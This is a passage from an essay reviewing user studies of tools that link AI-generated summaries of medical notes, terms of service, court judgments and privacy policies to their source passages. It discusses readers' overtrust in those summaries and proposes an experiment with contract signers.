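Traceable Text links each claim in a summary to a passage in the source. Kambhamettu and colleagues tested it over Zoom with 21 people, 20 of whom finished and were included in the main analysis. Most were recruited through a university's patient and family advisory council, and their median age was about 60.

Each person answered eight questions, each about a different medical note and its summary. Everyone had both texts, but the summary had links for only half of the questions. For four questions, the researchers chose summaries in which GPT-4 had made a real mistake, either by contradicting the note or by adding something the note did not establish. One summary mentioned extra tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the matching line of the note recorded the blood pressure as stable.

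The questions were deliberately tricky. To answer correctly, people had to notice that the summary and the note disagreed and work out which answer the note supported. Each question had five options, and people had to select every correct one, so a random guess had about a 3% chance of success.

| Summaries | Correct without links | Correct with links |
|---|---|---|
| With real hallucinations | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
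| Checked by doctors | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

The improvement on the faulty summaries is much too large to be due to chance, but the smaller one on the checked summaries could be (*p* = 0.08). Links also saved time. On the faulty summaries, people took an average of 1.8 minutes to answer with links and 2.9 minutes without them.

Without links, readers answered only 12.5% of the questions correctly, even though they had the original note, it was short, and the questions concerned the point the summary got wrong. Having the original therefore did little good by itself. These readers also felt about as confident as they did with links, so they could not have told from how sure they felt that they were wrong.

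Kambhamettu and colleagues chose the mistakes, so the 70% applies only when a reader's question involves one of them. Doctors who reviewed 34 of GPT-4's summaries of such notes reported fabrications in three and unsupported additions in three.

At the end of the session, people spent a few minutes reading one of their own medical notes with the links. Six started from the summary, and three of those followed every link. Five started from the note and used the summary to explain it. One person found an error in the note itself. Two wanted help with passages that the summary did not cover, which the links could not provide.

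### Finding what matters in a long contract

Huang and colleagues tested TermSight, which puts a short linked summary beside every passage. They used the terms of Reddit (14 policies) and the shopping site Poshmark (15 policies), and disguised both names. Each of the 20 people in the analysis had ten minutes to read one service's terms with TermSight and ten minutes to read the other's in a plain reading interface.

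The plain reader was a fairly strong baseline. It had a menu of policies and a clickable table of contents, and 17 people said it was easier to read than most terms of service they had seen.

Even so, 19 of the 20 people preferred TermSight, and the other had trouble scrolling its two columns with a trackpad. TermSight also did better on all seven ratings of the experience, including how easy the terms were to read, how well people thought they had understood them and how willing they would be to read more.

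After each reading session, people also answered six multiple-choice questions about the terms. They averaged 2.00 correct answers with TermSight and 2.15 with the plain reader. When asked to write down what they had learned, they recalled 1.54 correct facts with TermSight and 1.30 without it, a difference that was not significant. People felt they had understood more with TermSight, but their scores did not show that they had.

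The test had so few readers that it could have missed a small benefit or harm from TermSight. If each person's two scores were unrelated, the margin of error on the difference would be about three-quarters of a question either way.

The links in TermSight got people to open the contract. Nineteen people clicked from a summary to the original text, 17 times on average, and ten clicked from the text to a summary to check that they had understood a passage. Only three people clicked section headings, four times in total. Those four clicks were apparently also in TermSight, because 11 people used the headings at least once in the plain reader.

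Six people compared the summaries with the original text, mainly at the start, to decide how far to trust them. One read the full original text before looking at the summaries and their colours. He concluded that they were good and, as he told the researchers, "trusted it enough for the rest of the time." After that he mostly skimmed the summaries and clicked through when he wanted more detail.

His approach would work well if mistakes were spread evenly through the terms, but TermSight's labelling mistakes came from passages whose meaning depended on text elsewhere. The summary he checked could therefore have been accurate and a later one misleading. Another reader, who had worked with AI, was more cautious. He read the original privacy policy and returned to the summaries 11 times, using them as a guide without assuming they were correct.

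### Why the results differ

The two studies gave readers very different tasks. Kambhamettu and colleagues had readers look for the answer to a question in a note of about 300 words. Huang and colleagues gave readers ten minutes with more than a dozen policies and asked the questions afterwards, so readers had to guess what would matter and remember it.

Of the 172 passages that TermSight marked as relevant in the social media terms, six contained the answers to the questions. A reader with ten minutes would have about three and a half seconds for each marked passage. If she opened 17 of them at random, she would find, on average, 0.6 of the six she needed. A link can take her to a clause quickly, but she still has to choose which one to open.

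The experiments also compared different things. In the medical study, people always had a summary and only the links changed. The plain reader in the TermSight study lacked summaries, colours and definitions as well as links, so the result does not show what the links contributed. Huang and colleagues also did not plant any mistakes for careful readers to catch. They suggest that the summaries may have distracted readers from the original, that 12 words may have been too few, and that comparing the two texts may have used up reading time.

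Both results can therefore be right, and the customer in the invented contract could be in either position. When she signs, she has no particular question in mind, like the people reading Reddit's terms. By October she wants to know whether she can give notice while the dispute continues, so she is more like the people reading medical notes.

The medical study probably overstates her chances in October, because the linked passage in a medical note could directly contradict the summary, whereas the sentence about 60 days' notice seems to confirm her summary.

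People in both studies also had reasons to be diligent that an ordinary signer lacks. Kambhamettu and colleagues paid their participants $35 and watched them over Zoom. Huang and colleagues paid theirs $25 for 90 minutes and reminded them when five minutes and one minute were left.

### What later tests add

A study of court judgments found a result between the two. Chen and colleagues had 16 people without legal training read two Chinese theft judgments, each 14 pages long, one as a PDF and the other in JudgmentLens. JudgmentLens shows a summary, a timeline and a chart of the court's reasoning, all linked to the judgment. As in the medical study, participants had the questions in front of them while they read.

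| Measure | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Workload, out of 7 | 4.61 | 2.96 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Score on the questions, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.81 |

The rise in scores was not statistically reliable, although the other three differences were. Once again, people's impression of their own understanding improved more clearly than their answers did. The researchers had already checked the displayed facts and links by hand, so readers did not need to catch errors. Some links were still imprecise. One reader complained that a link opened several related passages, all of which had to be read again.

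*PageGuide* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a larger test of a browser extension that helps people find information on a web page and highlights the evidence there. Among 92 users, highlighting raised accuracy from 65% to 77% and cut checking time from 73 seconds to 67. It also helped people detect wrong answers without taking longer. On long, dense pages, which are more like contracts, accuracy rose from 53% to 62%, so people still answered incorrectly more than a third of the time.

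#### Doubting a text without correcting it

People who notice problems in a generated text do not always act on them. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, asked 26 NASA scientists and engineers to edit two 300-word drafts about Mars missions that a language model had written from four papers. Participants had ordinary source citations for one draft and the PaperTrail tool for the other. The tool breaks the model's answers and the papers into separate claims, then shows which claims in an answer lack support and which claims from the papers the answer leaves out.

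PaperTrail therefore lets readers see omissions, which most contract summaries do not. It made people more cautious, and their trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. But they did not edit the draft more. On a scale where 1 meant leaving the draft untouched, they averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations.

More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time, since the researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task and the software was slow. They also rated PaperTrail as harder to use. One found it cluttered on a small laptop, where its windows showed only a line or two at a time. Showing a contract and its summary side by side would be even more awkward on a phone.

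The editing score has a weakness. Someone who checked a draft carefully and found it sound would also have left it alone, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not judge whether the finished texts were any good. Still, the result suggests that marking omissions in a contract summary may not be enough, because a signer may see that the summary leaves out six clauses, trust it a little less and sign anyway.

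People use source links heavily when they cannot finish a task without them. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), 15 people experienced with academic papers had to revise a scientific claim in light of the evidence. They used a tool that sorts passages from the cited papers by whether they support or contradict the claim, and opened passages in the original papers a median of 20 times. Their revised claims earned an average grade of 4.00, compared with 2.87 when they used a simpler tool that also linked to the source.

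Signing a contract is more like the NASA staff's task than like revising a claim. Revising a claim requires evidence, but the NASA staff could hand in the draft almost unchanged, and a reader can sign without opening anything.

### Designs that prompt or require checking

A signing screen could prompt people to check the summary before they sign. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes a writing tool called InkSync that highlights generated text that appears to contain new information and asks the user to verify it. A contract tool could do the same with any statement it could not match to a clause, but this would not flag a condition that the summary left out.

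Another option is to change what people see first. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above a model's explanation, because an explanation may make people less inclined to open the sources. In a contract, the customer would then see the renewal clause first and the summary below it. A stricter design would reveal the summary only after she had read the clause, so that "You can cancel" could not influence how she read it. Huang and colleagues mention this idea but say there is little evidence on how it works with texts people find discouraging.

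#### An experiment with consent screens

The closest thing to a test of these designs is a study of privacy policies. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 American parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent saw one of six versions of the app's privacy policy. All six contained the full text, and parents had to scroll to the end to continue. They then answered six questions without going back to the policy, and needed five correct answers to pass.

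| What the screen added to the policy | Passed first time | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Highlighting of key terms | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Highlighting and plain explanations | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Highlighting, in six timed sections | 30.6% | 24.5% |
| Highlighting and explanations, in six timed sections | 14.5% | 43.6% |
| Seven timed slides recapping the policy | 41.7% | 31.2% |

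The recap, which is the closest to showing a summary after the contract, had the best result. But its lead over the plain policy was not statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. The slides may also account for most of that result. Each of the seven slides stayed on screen for at least five seconds, so together they took at least 35 seconds. The median time for the policy and slides together was 70 seconds, so at least half of these parents spent no more than 35 seconds on the policy itself.

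Readers spent a median of ten seconds on the plain policy, even though everyone had to scroll to the end. This is a reason to doubt that making signers open a key clause before they can sign will get them to read it. The software can ensure that the sentence about fees appears on the customer's screen, but not that she reads it.

Forcing her to open it could even leave her worse off. If she later claimed she did not know about the condition, the provider could produce a record that she opened it on the day she signed. The record would be useful evidence that the provider had pointed the condition out, whether or not she had understood it.

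#### Making people pass a test

Ma and colleagues also tried requiring parents to show they had understood. In the two versions with explanations and the one with slides, parents who failed the comprehension questions reviewed the material and answered the same questions again. Anyone who failed twice could not consent.

Of the 113 who took the second test, 75 improved their scores, but only 29 passed. The requirement stopped 84 of the 151 parents in these groups from consenting. Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing the questions twice.

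In the other three versions, parents could consent whatever their score. Of the 110 who failed, 107 consented, almost exactly the same proportion as among those who passed. Their decision was hypothetical, and they may have thought the app looked harmless, but clicking "I agree" did not show whether a parent had understood the policy.

Few senders would pay for a signing screen that turned away more than half their customers. One question about an expensive clause might be more acceptable, particularly if the clause stayed on the screen. The provider in the example could ask, "If you are disputing a charge, can you give notice before you pay it?" A customer who answered yes would see the sentence about fees and the definition together, then try again.

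Testing a customer on the contract before she signs would give her the kind of task that links seem to help with most, answering a definite question about a short piece of text. But somebody has to choose the question. A provider that wanted quick signatures could ask about the monthly price, which everyone already knows, and then boast that all its customers had passed.

### The missing experiment

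None of these experiments showed a faulty contract summary to people who were about to sign the contract. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), which presents a tool that simplifies privacy policies for people with limited literacy, also notes that few studies have tested whether generated summaries improve informed consent.

Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictitious model Theta is a good template because they varied the links and the accuracy of the answers separately. A contract version could randomly assign signers to a summary with or without clause links. Within each group, some people would get an accurate summary, some would get one with a false statement, and others would get one that left out an important condition. False statements and omissions need separate groups because links may help with one but not the other.

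The study would need people who are signing a real contract, have something to lose and are not being watched. Researchers could write a small contract of their own, since planting an error in the summary of someone's lease would be indefensible. They might hire people to fill in weekly surveys for two months and offer a $20 bonus to anyone who claimed it in writing by a certain date and had no surveys outstanding. One version of the summary would give the date but omit the survey condition.

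The researchers could then record who opened the clause, ask people, when they signed, what they had to do to get the bonus, and see who claimed it correctly. Afterwards they would explain the experiment and pay everyone the $20.

Such an experiment would need far more people than the studies of reading tools have had. If 10% of signers spotted the missing condition without links and 15% did with them, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each, they would expect two people to spot it in one group and three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

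A signing platform could run a version of this study without planting any errors. It could show links to a random half of its signers and have lawyers check a sample of the summaries for the model's own mistakes. Comparing the two halves would show whether people with wrong summaries opened the clause more often, or asked the sender more questions, when they had a link. The researchers would also need to contact the signers again months later, when some had tried to leave their contracts.
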